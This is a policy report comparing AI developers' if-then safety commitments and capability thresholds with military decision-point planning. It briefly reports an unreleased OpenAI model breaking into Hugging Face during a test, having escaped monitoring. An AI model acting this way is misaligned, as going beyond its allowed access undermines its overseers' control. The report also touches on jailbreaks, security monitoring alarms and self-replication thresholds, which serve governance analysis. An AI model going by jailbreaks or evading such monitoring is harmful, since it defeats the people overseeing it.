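# If-then commitments for frontier AI compared with military decision points

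## Military decision points and AI if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a published rule that if an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches a stated capability, its developer must have stated safeguards in place or delay development or deployment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early and influential set of these rules in September 2023, and most of the large developers have followed. A company usually gathers its commitments in one document, known generally as a frontier safety framework, though each company chooses its own name for it. A capability threshold is the level of ability named in the "if", and a trigger is the observation or finding that counts as reaching it. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse and protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone who copied them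 could use to run the model on other computers.

These rules address a timing problem. Nobody can predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability, and good safeguards take months to build. A developer that waits for proof of danger may have nothing ready, but building every safeguard immediately means spending heavily on protection against abilities its models may not have for years.

Military planners face the same problem. A commander cannot be sure what the enemy will do, and troops, fuel and bridges take days to move. Staffs therefore work out beforehand which decisions the commander is likely to face, what information would settle each one, and which alternative plans must be ready by then. The practice has exact terms and a frank professional literature on how headquarters get it wrong, so it offers a standard for examining AI if-then commitments.

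### Decision points, branches and sequels

The definitions below come from the December 2020 revision of Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. It is the main planning text of US joint doctrine, the shared guidance for operations the American armed services conduct together. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* gives the revision date. Outsiders cannot easily check for a later edition because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, only holders of a Defense Department access card can open the full list of doctrine publications.

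A decision point is a point in space and time at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a specific course of action. Expecting the decision allows the staff to prepare for it. An enemy attack may come at any hour, but the staff can foresee weeks ahead that the commander will have to decide whether to commit the reserve. They can then ask what the commander will want to know and write most of the order in advance.

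A branch is an option built into the plan for changing a force's mission, orientation or direction of movement if events don't go as the planners expected. A sequel is the next operation or phase, which depends on whether the current one ends in success, stalemate or defeat. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper from the division that observes and trains American headquarters, gives shifting the main effort and redistributing forces as examples of branch decisions. Its examples of sequel decisions include withdrawal and the move to a phase in which troops support a civil authority. A force can easily plan a branch without a sequel. For example, it may know how to break off an advance but not have considered what to do after it stops.

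### What the commander needs to know

Joint doctrine calls the most important questions raised by every decision point the commander's critical information requirements, meaning the pieces of information that the commander identifies as critical to a timely decision. These are either priority intelligence requirements, which concern the adversary or the surroundings, or friendly force information requirements, which concern the readiness of one's own side.

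*Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024), an article for staff officers in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes how a military staff handles intelligence questions. Any section of the staff can propose one. The intelligence directorate sorts the proposals, and the commander approves the final list. The directorate then breaks each approved question into smaller ones and matches them to the aircraft, sensors or units best placed to answer. Its collection plan also sets when each report is due and who receives it. Since surveillance is scarce, a priority intelligence requirement has to serve at least one decision point.

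The planning staffs usually draft the friendly force questions, which Bolton and Prescott think doctrine neglects. They argue that facts about the adversary are of little value to a commander who does not know which forces are free to act on them. Some headquarters have added a third kind of question, about the host nation, which is not in the doctrinal definition. Joint Staff J7 observed this practice in 2010 at the international coalition's joint command in Afghanistan, which depended on Afghan institutions for much of what it was trying to do.

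Staffs often confuse these requirements with news. A commander may need to hear about a serious accident at once without having to make any decision about the course of the operation. Doctrine writers keep a separate list for such events. Bolton and Prescott found headquarters mixing up the two lists in recent exercises. When that happens, a list meant to direct attention to the next decision fills up with incidents.

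### The if-and-then rule

As a remedy, Bolton and Prescott recommend planning backward. A staff first writes down the decisions it expects, then asks what information each would require. The simplest tool is a table they call a decision support matrix, and its simplest form is an "if-and-then" rule. The staff begins by stating the issue and the decision. The "if" is what the commander must learn about the adversary or the surroundings. The "and" is what must be true of the commander's own forces before the decision makes sense. The "then" is the decision, or a request for one if the matter belongs to a higher headquarters.

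In an invented example, a task force supplies a port city by truck over a single bridge. The enemy keeps its rocket launchers in a depot, out of range of the bridge. A longer road to the north is in poor repair. The staff foresees two decisions.

| Decision foreseen | If | And | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to move supply to the northern road (a branch) | Launchers have left the depot and are heading toward the bridge | Engineers have repaired the road, and there are trucks and fuel for the longer trip | The commander orders the switch |
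| Whether to hand over the port (a sequel) | The city has been quiet for a month and local police patrol it | A small guard force is ready to stay behind | The commander asks higher headquarters to approve the handover |

Suppose that switching to the northern road takes 36 hours, and that the launchers need 48 hours to get from the depot to a firing position. If the staff asks whether launchers are within range of the bridge, even an accurate answer will come too late, because the rockets will fall while the trucks are still changing roads. If it asks whether launchers have left the depot, a prompt report leaves 12 hours to spare. The trigger has to come early enough for one's own side to respond before the danger arrives.

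The "and" is useful even earlier, during planning. If the launchers move while the northern road is full of craters, the commander will understand the threat but have no good way to meet it. A staff that fills in the matrix properly finds this out weeks beforehand, when there is time to send engineers to repair the road.

The order should also be drafted before the decision is made. Bolton and Prescott want a contingency plan behind every approved decision point, with draft changes to the chain of command and the timetable, so that once the commander decides, the staff only has to finish the orders and send them out. They worry about the lag between a decision and its effect on the ground, which can be long for a large joint force. They also suggest keeping a standing list of common decisions, such as committing a reserve or moving from one phase to the next, and rehearsing them in exercises.

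Some decisions exceed a commander's authority, as the second row of the table shows, and the staff should know which ones before they arise. When the conditions for such a decision are met, the staff alerts the higher headquarters, whose commander approves or refuses the recommended course.

The matrix helps a staff predict when the conditions are likely to hold, but Bolton and Prescott leave the judgment of when to decide to the commander, even when every condition in a row is ticked. In the example, the commander might switch roads early on a rumor, or keep using the bridge for one more day because the hospital has run out of blood. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have likewise described military doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations.

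### How much a staff can foresee

Military writers disagree about how widely this method applies. Bolton and Prescott complain that staffs write information requirements that aren't linked to any decision, and that organizations keep fighting from the original plan after the situation has changed. They propose tying information requirements more closely to decision points.

A Joint Staff J7 paper from four years earlier, which gives its author's views and not official policy, had a different emphasis. It reported that senior commanders had found the decision-point approach too narrow. The approach suited predictable, time-sensitive events, and it drew analysts away from the slower work of judging whether a campaign was succeeding. At higher levels of command, the environment is so complex that planners struggle to predict every decision, and some of their branches and sequels may never yield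 a precise decision point. The information behind a major decision is more likely to come from a broad assessment, or from talking to partners, than from a report that answers one question on a list.

The gap between Joint Staff J7 and Bolton and Prescott is smaller than it first appears. Joint Staff J7 explicitly warns against giving up on branches and sequels, and wants staffs to develop the requirements during planning. Bolton and Prescott want the requirements to inform the assessment of a campaign. They still differ about precision, which matters for the AI rules. Launchers leaving a depot are a precise trigger, while "the campaign is failing" is a vague one because someone has to weigh a great deal of evidence before saying so. Capability thresholds for AI models mostly resemble the second case.

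### The if-then commitment

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest early account of the idea. Karnofsky writes as an advocate, since he had helped develop the idea the year before, had been encouraging companies to adopt it, and later joined Anthropic. He defines an if-then commitment as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if needed to have them in place in time.

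Karnofsky was concerned about dangers, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, that could arrive quickly or not for a long time. The first purpose of the commitments was to prepare for these dangers without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A conditional rule imposes most of its burden only once its condition is met. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about the pace of AI can therefore support the same rule, because those who expect the dangerous ability soon also expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come expect the rule to require little more than some testing.

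This works as long as both sides would recognize the ability when they saw it. If the threshold is vague, the two sides will stop arguing about pace only to argue about whether a particular model has met the threshold, and by then a product launch may depend on the answer.

The second purpose was to try out regulation. Companies would adopt the rules voluntarily, learn which tests and safeguards were practical, and build agreement on a version that governments could later enforce. Legislators in California and the European Union have since taken up parts of these rules. Karnofsky also expected the commitments to help companies plan, because a developer that predicts when its models will reach a threshold can work backward from that date to staff its teams. He cites Anthropic's report that its security and misuse teams, among others, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting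 the company's next requirements in time.

His main example concerns weapons advice. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model can do this, two things must hold:

- the developer deploys it only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get the advice;
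- the developer stores it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

Developers need both safeguards, reliable refusals and secure model weights. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to comply anyway. Even if a model resisted every jailbreak, anyone who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing. A developer that cannot manage both safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought that in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

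He also recommends a buffer. A direct test, in which novices try to build and release a real weapon with a model's help, is out of the question, so most tests are much easier than the task they stand for. A developer can therefore commit to act when the results suggest that the ability is near. The trigger was set at the depot instead of the bridge for the same reason.

In 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models probably could not yet help in this way. Developers soon lost that confidence, and in May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that ability.

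Karnofsky defines and illustrates the AI rule without referring to military planning, and Bolton and Prescott do not discuss commitments by AI developers, so the comparison between them is this report's own interpretation. Anthropic instead drew on laboratory safety, modeling its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which match precautions to the danger of the organism. But an AI developer's position is closer to a commander's, because the developer has to make decisions while still finding out how dangerous its model is, whereas a laboratory usually knows what it is handling before the work begins.

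The military standard still has to be applied with some care, because a decision support matrix serves a commander, who may overrule it, while an if-then commitment is a promise to outsiders. That promise is useful to them only if it limits what the company does once keeping it has become difficult.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic's September 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter requirements than the last. The company promised to pause deployment and development where necessary to meet those requirements, but has since withdrawn that promise. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. As Karnofsky describes the early version, it sorted capabilities into four levels, from low to critical, in each of four areas of risk. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further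 only if that risk was high or lower.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, named critical capability levels and listed possible safeguards for deployment and for the security of the weights. It did not at first specify the safeguards for each level. The company would decide those case by case and said it intended to draw up the mapping later. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take additional measures, such as more precise tests. In the terms of the matrix, the framework defined the "if" but left much of the "then" to be decided when the condition was met.

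The idea became an international pledge the same month. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signers included Zhipu AI of China, Samsung, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, as well as the large American developers. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define in them the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation.

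Besides promising to add safeguards, the companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The pledge was voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds, with outside advice where appropriate. How much the pledge forbids therefore depends on each company's thresholds, which it can change by publishing a new version of its framework.

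By December 2025, twelve companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI, had published frameworks, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped develop the original idea. The count shows how widely developers have adopted the format. It is weaker evidence about the commitments themselves, because a framework could be counted before it linked thresholds to safeguards, as Google DeepMind's first version would have been.

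## The two forms compared line by line

A company can publish a framework and still find its rules inadequate when it has to make a decision. One way to check a rule is to rewrite it as an entry in a decision support matrix, the table of if-then rules that military staff officers use, and look for empty cells.

Rewriting an if-then commitment as a military decision point moves the safeguards from the "then" to the "and". The "then" becomes a decision, which for an AI developer is usually whether to release a model or continue developing it. The military version is therefore "if the model has the ability, and the safeguards are good enough, then release it". It also needs a line for when the model has the ability but the safeguards are not good enough.

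### Three commitments as table entries

The weapons entry below comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026. It covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning known types; Anthropic has a separate threshold for new ones. The cyber entry comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI has promised to revise that framework but still used it in September 2026 to rate models in *Path to Astra*. Google DeepMind's entry gives the general rule for any critical capability level from the company's first framework, published in May 2024. Later editions may have filled some of the blanks in that entry, so the findings about current rules are based only on the other two companies' entries.

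| | Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI: "High" cyber capability | Google DeepMind: any critical capability level (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model help people with basic training make and use a catastrophic weapon? | Can the model remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks? | Is the model close to the critical level? |
| If | It can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | It reaches a warning level |
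| And (own readiness) | Misuse filters, access controls, jailbreak testing and security at least as strong as today's | Security and misuse safeguards of a "High" standard, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | *Blank:* possible safeguards listed, none assigned to the level |
| Then | Keep the model in service. If protections weaken, report it and consider a pause | Release the model. If safeguards fall short, hold it back | If safeguards are not ready, pause or take other measures, such as more precise tests |
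| Decision owner | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company |
| Time | *Blank:* a reporting schedule, but no lead time for safeguards | Before release; for security, during development. *Blank:* lead time | By the warning level. *Blank:* lead time |
| Orders drafted in advance | Existing protections. *Blank:* how to withdraw or restrict a model | An appendix of illustrative safeguards | A list of possible safeguards |

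Anthropic's readiness cell describes protections the company already runs, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic commits to keeping these protections at least as strong. It expects them to support a good argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights. It does not guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

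The companies differ most in what they commit to do when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Anthropic commits to delay only for models that have passed its automated-research threshold, and only under certain conditions concerning its competitors. For the weapons entry, it promises to report noteworthy changes in its protections and adds that it "would strongly consider" a pause. That entry describes the safeguards in much more detail than what Anthropic would do without them.

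OpenAI's "if" has a different weakness, because the company has published two versions of it. Under the framework, a High model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described the same level as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting is easier than automating, but a well-defended system may be harder to attack than a reasonably hardened one, so a model could meet either description without meeting the other. An intelligence directorate given two such versions of a question would have to ask the commander which one to answer.

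### Where the blanks fall

The military literature suggests that readiness and time will be the usual gaps. Bolton and Prescott think doctrine neglects questions about one's own forces. They also advise staffs to note the decision each information requirement supports and the expected time of that decision.

The prediction about readiness is mostly wrong for the current AI rules. Both companies say what kinds of safeguards they want, and OpenAI varies them with the use of the model. But these descriptions are standards, like "The northern road must be passable." They provide only part of a friendly force information requirement, which is a question that someone must answer by a deadline, such as "Have the engineers repaired the road, and who will report it by Thursday?"

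Anthropic has published something close to the second kind, outside the weapons entry. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the test was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programs it ran from April to September. A staff officer would recognize this as a proper readiness question, but Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public goals and not hard commitments. Its policy lists this goal under the automated-research threshold, and nothing in the weapons entry depends on the answer.

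Readiness matters even more because both companies have already crossed these thresholds, or act as if they had. Anthropic has applied its stricter weapons safeguards since May 2025. OpenAI had rated several models High by August 2026, and a month later it designated Astra, then an upcoming model, as its first at the next level, Critical. Bolton and Prescott tell staffs to lower the priority of questions that no longer matter and concentrate on the next decision. Once the launchers have left the depot, for example, staffs can stop asking whether they are still there. In both entries, the question that matters now is whether the safeguards still hold, which concerns the developer's own side.

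The prediction about time is better supported. Neither company's entry gives the time it will take to build the safeguards or the time before a model will need them, which are the equivalents of the two times the staff compared in the port example.

Anthropic's original policy came closer to this by calling for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods using it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of what further scaling would bring, saying that the science of testing could not support a precise figure. That is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure but a weaker reason to publish no estimate, because a military staff that cannot time the launchers to the hour still plans on a range of times.

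A threshold can give a developer time to prepare, as another entry in the same table shows. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would. This level is an early milestone, by which OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the investments it will need at the Critical level.

The cyber entry in OpenAI's framework did not specify when to start planning for High capability, but the company made that decision in practice. Its models' score in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the player must break into a system to retrieve a hidden item, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. This resembled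 acting at a military decision point, except that people chose the timing from a trend instead of a trigger set in advance.

The AI commitments also contain few detailed draft orders. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set no safeguard standard and only required the company to halt further development until it had specified one. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then spent weeks defining stricter requirements for its research systems and moving work onto them. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. Bolton and Prescott want draft orders in order to shorten this kind of delay.

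One rule in the same OpenAI document fills every cell, though it concerns a security alarm rather than a capability threshold. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alarm is false. The monitoring behind this rule adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

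Unlike an alarm, which goes off at a particular moment, a capability finding emerges from many tests. Acting on it may also hold up a product for months, while pausing one task for an alarm causes little disruption. A developer could still adopt part of the alarm rule by giving itself a fixed number of days to rule out a dangerous ability and treating the threshold as crossed if it failed. OpenAI acted on a similar default, without the deadline, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

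### Preparing a choice and binding it

A commander may overrule the matrix, but a commitment has to limit the developer if it is to reassure anyone. Naming the decision-maker in the table is therefore enough for a military matrix, which is meant to show whom to contact. But if someone worries that the chief executive will put the product first, a commitment that leaves the decision to the chief executive does not address that worry.

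Developers have been moving toward the military form on this point. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do as a company from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to promise that it would do the latter on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company created its framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability" and for planning what to do next, a description that would also fit a staff officer's matrix.

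OpenAI published that description on August 7, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Its framework called for it to "halt further development" at that level. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether it kept its rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level and whether the new requirements count as the missing standard. A commander would probably call the response a reasonable adaptation, but anyone who had relied on the word "halt" had to accept OpenAI's own answers to both questions.

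Anthropic's experience is an argument for leaving developers some freedom. It dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and it now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. A company that commits to the wrong safeguard may keep its promise without protecting anyone. A partial solution is to commit to a procedure instead. Anthropic can still go ahead with a risky model, but it commits to publishing its reasons every three to six months. If those reasons rest heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, more people have to approve the decision. Outsiders can at least check whether a report appeared and read the reasons in it.

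The best reply to the objection is that a promise needs more preparation than a plan. A commander who finds the northern road full of craters can keep using the bridge, ration supplies or ask for ships. A developer that has promised certain safeguards and does not have them can only stop or break its word. The gaps in timing and drafted orders therefore matter more, if anything, for a binding commitment. The comparison does not extend to discretion, however, because a decision matrix can leave the final judgment to the commander, while a commitment has to specify what the developer's judgment cannot override.

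### Developers produce their own triggers

An AI developer builds the thing it is watching for. It decides when a training run starts, how large the run is and when testing begins, so it can delay the "if" until the "and" is true. The staff in the port example does not control the depot it watches, so the commander cannot keep the enemy's launchers there until his engineers have finished the road.

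Companies have recently used this power. OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and on August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards on smaller runs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused general release of new advanced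 models.

The blank time cells are partly excusable because a developer decides when to release its model. A company willing to hold a model for as long as necessary can use "before external deployment" as a deadline without predicting how long the safeguards will take. A commander could not rely on a deadline like that, because he cannot postpone an enemy's attack.

The excuse covers only harm that begins with release. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. The deadline for such dangers has to come before the relevant training or testing. OpenAI's entry partly addresses this by calling for security controls during development and safeguards before large-scale internal use.

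Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short. Even if six more generations of models followed the takeoff of self-improvement, an assumption he calls optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. The rule also falls short of the matrix's standard because, in the wording Häggström quotes, it sets a time but no condition that must also be met. The wait ends on a date regardless of what the company has learned by then.

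Developers do not fully control their triggers, because they cannot control what comes out of training. OpenAI based its August conclusion about Astra on a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A developer can choose when it might be surprised, and it may also foresee that a threshold will be crossed. In November, Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met because of what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A company that can make such a forecast earlier has less excuse for unready safeguards.

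Rivals are the other limit on a developer's control. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. For a company that reasons this way, competitors' progress has the same role as the launchers. The question about lead time therefore still applies despite the objection, but in a different form. A developer has to estimate how long its safeguards will take and how long it is prepared to hold a model back while others continue.

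Anthropic has written part of that calculation into its policy, in an appendix that resembles a military decision table more closely than anything in the weapons entry does. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic comes to believe it no longer has a significant lead. The condition about competitors is, in military terms, a priority intelligence requirement, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to answer it.

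## How a developer learns that a threshold has been crossed

A developer can examine its own models far more closely than its competitors' models, but it still has to find out what its own models can do. Nobody can directly observe whether a model would "significantly help" someone build a weapon, so a developer, like a military intelligence staff, has to break that question into testable indicators and decide who tests them and who receives the results.

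### From the wording to a test result

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for helping relatively unskilled people make biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of these thresholds and what each company had concluded about its own models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novice" actors | Actors with low to medium resources |
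| How much help | Significant help in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios |
| Finding | Treated Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Mythos Preview (April 2026) as over the threshold, as a precaution | Treated GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as over the threshold, as a precaution | Judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the threshold (November 2025) |

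A tester can only estimate whether a model has crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, because it depends on harm in the outside world. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds depend on what the model does for its user, which a tester can at least try out. Anthropic's baseline includes the chatbots already in wide use by 2023 and OpenAI's does not, so the same model gives more additional help by OpenAI's measure.

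None of this wording specifies a test, so Anthropic chose several indicators for Claude Mythos Preview and set a mark for each. More than a dozen experts tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, the mark Anthropic had set as a meaningful sign that the model had reached the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. In another trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

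The evidence was mixed. The model scored 57% on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 22%, but nobody using it produced a complete protocol. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had passed the threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway.

OpenAI also sets some marks in advance. *GPT-5.5*, the system card (safety document) that OpenAI published with the model, describes a biochemistry test on which a 30% jump over the previous model would have led to further investigation. The score rose by 1.35 points. Reaching the mark would have led to more tests and not directly to more safeguards, much as a commander might respond to a report by sending a second patrol to look at the depot.

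Developers often run their own private tests, which Anterola and colleagues see as an obstacle to outside verification. They also bring in outside testers, usually for a short time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, examined two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, two weeks before the release. The released model differed slightly from both, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests.

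Deadlines for these findings can be less strict than they appear. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Because the 30 days start at that determination rather than when employees begin using the model, a slow assessment delays the report.

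The results go first to each company's own safety staff, and the public usually learns of them from the system card. The essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic was late even by its own rules. Whether it was depends partly on when the company first deployed the model publicly.

### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was closer to an intelligence collection plan than its current policy is. It set out tests chosen in advance, a fixed testing interval and a numerical margin of safety. In October 2024 the company changed all three and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The company also changed the trigger for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

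| | Before October 2024 | After October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand |
| Buffer | Sixfold, in effective compute | Informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add | The science of testing could not support a precise figure |
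| Interval | Three months of improvements made after initial training | Six months of such improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute | Frequent testing left teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods |
| Autonomous replication | An automatic trigger for stricter safeguards | A checkpoint that leads to more tests and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, the ability did not call for the stricter safeguards |

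Requiring an affirmative case instead of a fixed test made the policy more demanding, at least on paper, because the developer has to explain why the model is still some distance from the threshold. A fixed test can give a reassuring result simply because it missed the relevant ability. Anthropic also dropped a rule about spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, and promised instead to match the effort it expected from adversaries. Testing at that level comes closer to showing what a defender needs to know.

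Outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument. Anterola and colleagues object that Anthropic's later policy leaves the finding that a threshold has been crossed to each model's system card, instead of settling in advance which results would count. Anthropic partly concedes this in its current policy, which acknowledges that the company cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will be decisive, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

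In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" teams of experts make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help. It argued that the danger it had in mind was something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. On May 26 it changed the threshold to a model that can replace one of a small number of top specialists in designing and deploying such a weapon.

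The new wording is easier to test, and Anthropic disclosed the problem before fixing it. But an outsider who had relied on the old wording would have seen Anthropic decide that a model had not crossed the threshold, even though the model arguably met it as written. Because a threshold is also a promise, a developer should ideally revise it before there is a model that might meet it.

The longer test interval also gave capabilities more time to grow unnoticed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. Testing twice as often would catch such growth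 earlier, but only if the tests were good enough to detect it, and Anthropic had lengthened the interval out of concern for test quality. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count that nine of twelve published frameworks contain some requirement on how often to test.

Some developers still use numerical triggers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists xAI, which sets thresholds by scores on public benchmarks, and the coding company Magic, where a high enough score leads to dangerous-capability tests and safeguards or a halt. Anyone can see whether a model has passed a public score, but that doesn't establish whether the score corresponds to a real danger, so Anthropic's doubts about fixed tests apply fully here.

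### Triggers that respond to uncertainty

If the staff in the port example waits for proof that the launchers have left the depot, it may run out of time. It could instead act on the first suspicious report, or act unless someone confirms that the launchers are still there. For a developer, the equivalent of the first option is an early warning, a test result set below the threshold so that a model reaches it before gaining the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations with specific alert thresholds. The equivalent of the second is a "cannot rule out" rule, under which a developer treats the threshold as crossed unless its tests show otherwise.

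The second kind of trigger is useful because a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it can't do it. A model that can complete a simulated attack one time in five will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and better prompting or more computing power might have raised its chances. For this reason, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. The companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted three leading developers that had done this because their models might help create biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with GPT-5, though OpenAI acknowledged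 that it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold.

OpenAI's High rating for cyber is similar. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the rating as a conservative posture that "canary thresholds" may trigger. These thresholds are meant to give warning before the danger is certain.

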